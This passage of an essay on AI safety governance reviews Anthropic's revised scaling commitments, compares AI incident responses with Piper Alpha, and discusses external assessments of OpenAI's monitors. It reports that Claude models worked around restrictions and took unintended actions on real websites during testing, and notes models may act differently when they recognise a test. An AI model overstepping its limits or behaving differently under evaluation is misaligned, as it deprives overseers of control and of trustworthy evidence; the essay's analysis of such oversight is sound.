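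The defense is that the old promise was already conditional, and that saying so openly is better than a commitment nobody expects the company to keep. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it might have fallen behind developers who take less care. If it had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI also notes that the company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger enormous costs. GovAI's analysts began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive, mainly because of the new reports and goals.

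This defense explains why Anthropic changed its policy, but it does not fully answer the charge. The exception in the old policy required Anthropic to show that a rival had gone ahead without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, the company instead starts with weaker commitments and adds stronger protection if others do so or if it has a clear lead. People who relied on the original promise, such as employees, customers or legislators, lost something even if the footnote had warned them. They now have reason to give Anthropic's remaining promises less weight until the company has kept one despite serious harm to its own interests.

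Version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Any company is free to do so, so the statement does not restore the earlier commitment.

### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. As with OpenAI's breach, the danger arose during the company's own testing, before customers were involved.

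Cutting off a model's internet access during a test directly reduces the harm the test can do, and this benefit is clear without estimating a probability. However, it also weakens the evidence from the test, because a model may behave differently without a connection or recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic's action lowered the risk from testing but did not show how often a released model may take unauthorized actions.

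### What outsiders decided

AI companies have mainly changed their safeguards and the thresholds that trigger them, while older industries sometimes changed the risk limit itself or who decides. Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds without quantifying the harm, and xAI removed numerical limits from its rules for accepting risk.

The AI companies did better than older industries at changing their safeguards quickly after an incident. OpenAI changed its controls within weeks of a breach that apparently injured nobody. Britain took four years to move to offshore safety cases, and did so only after 167 people had died on Piper Alpha. A software company can add a monitor much faster than an oil company can rebuild a platform. Quick changes after minor incidents matter a great deal if the next incident could be a major one.

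After Piper Alpha, a judge led a public inquiry, and the government moved safety decisions to a different regulator. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI itself decided what had gone wrong, which safeguards would have prevented it, what new safeguards it needed and when training could resume. Legislators in California and Europe had required companies to publish their rules but had not set a level of risk that could have kept Astra off the market.

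OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company to independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, a process for resolving disputes and rules on conflicts of interest. The assessors could find that a safeguard is weaker than OpenAI believes, but if they found that the monitors missed one dangerous action in 100, OpenAI would still decide whether that was too many.
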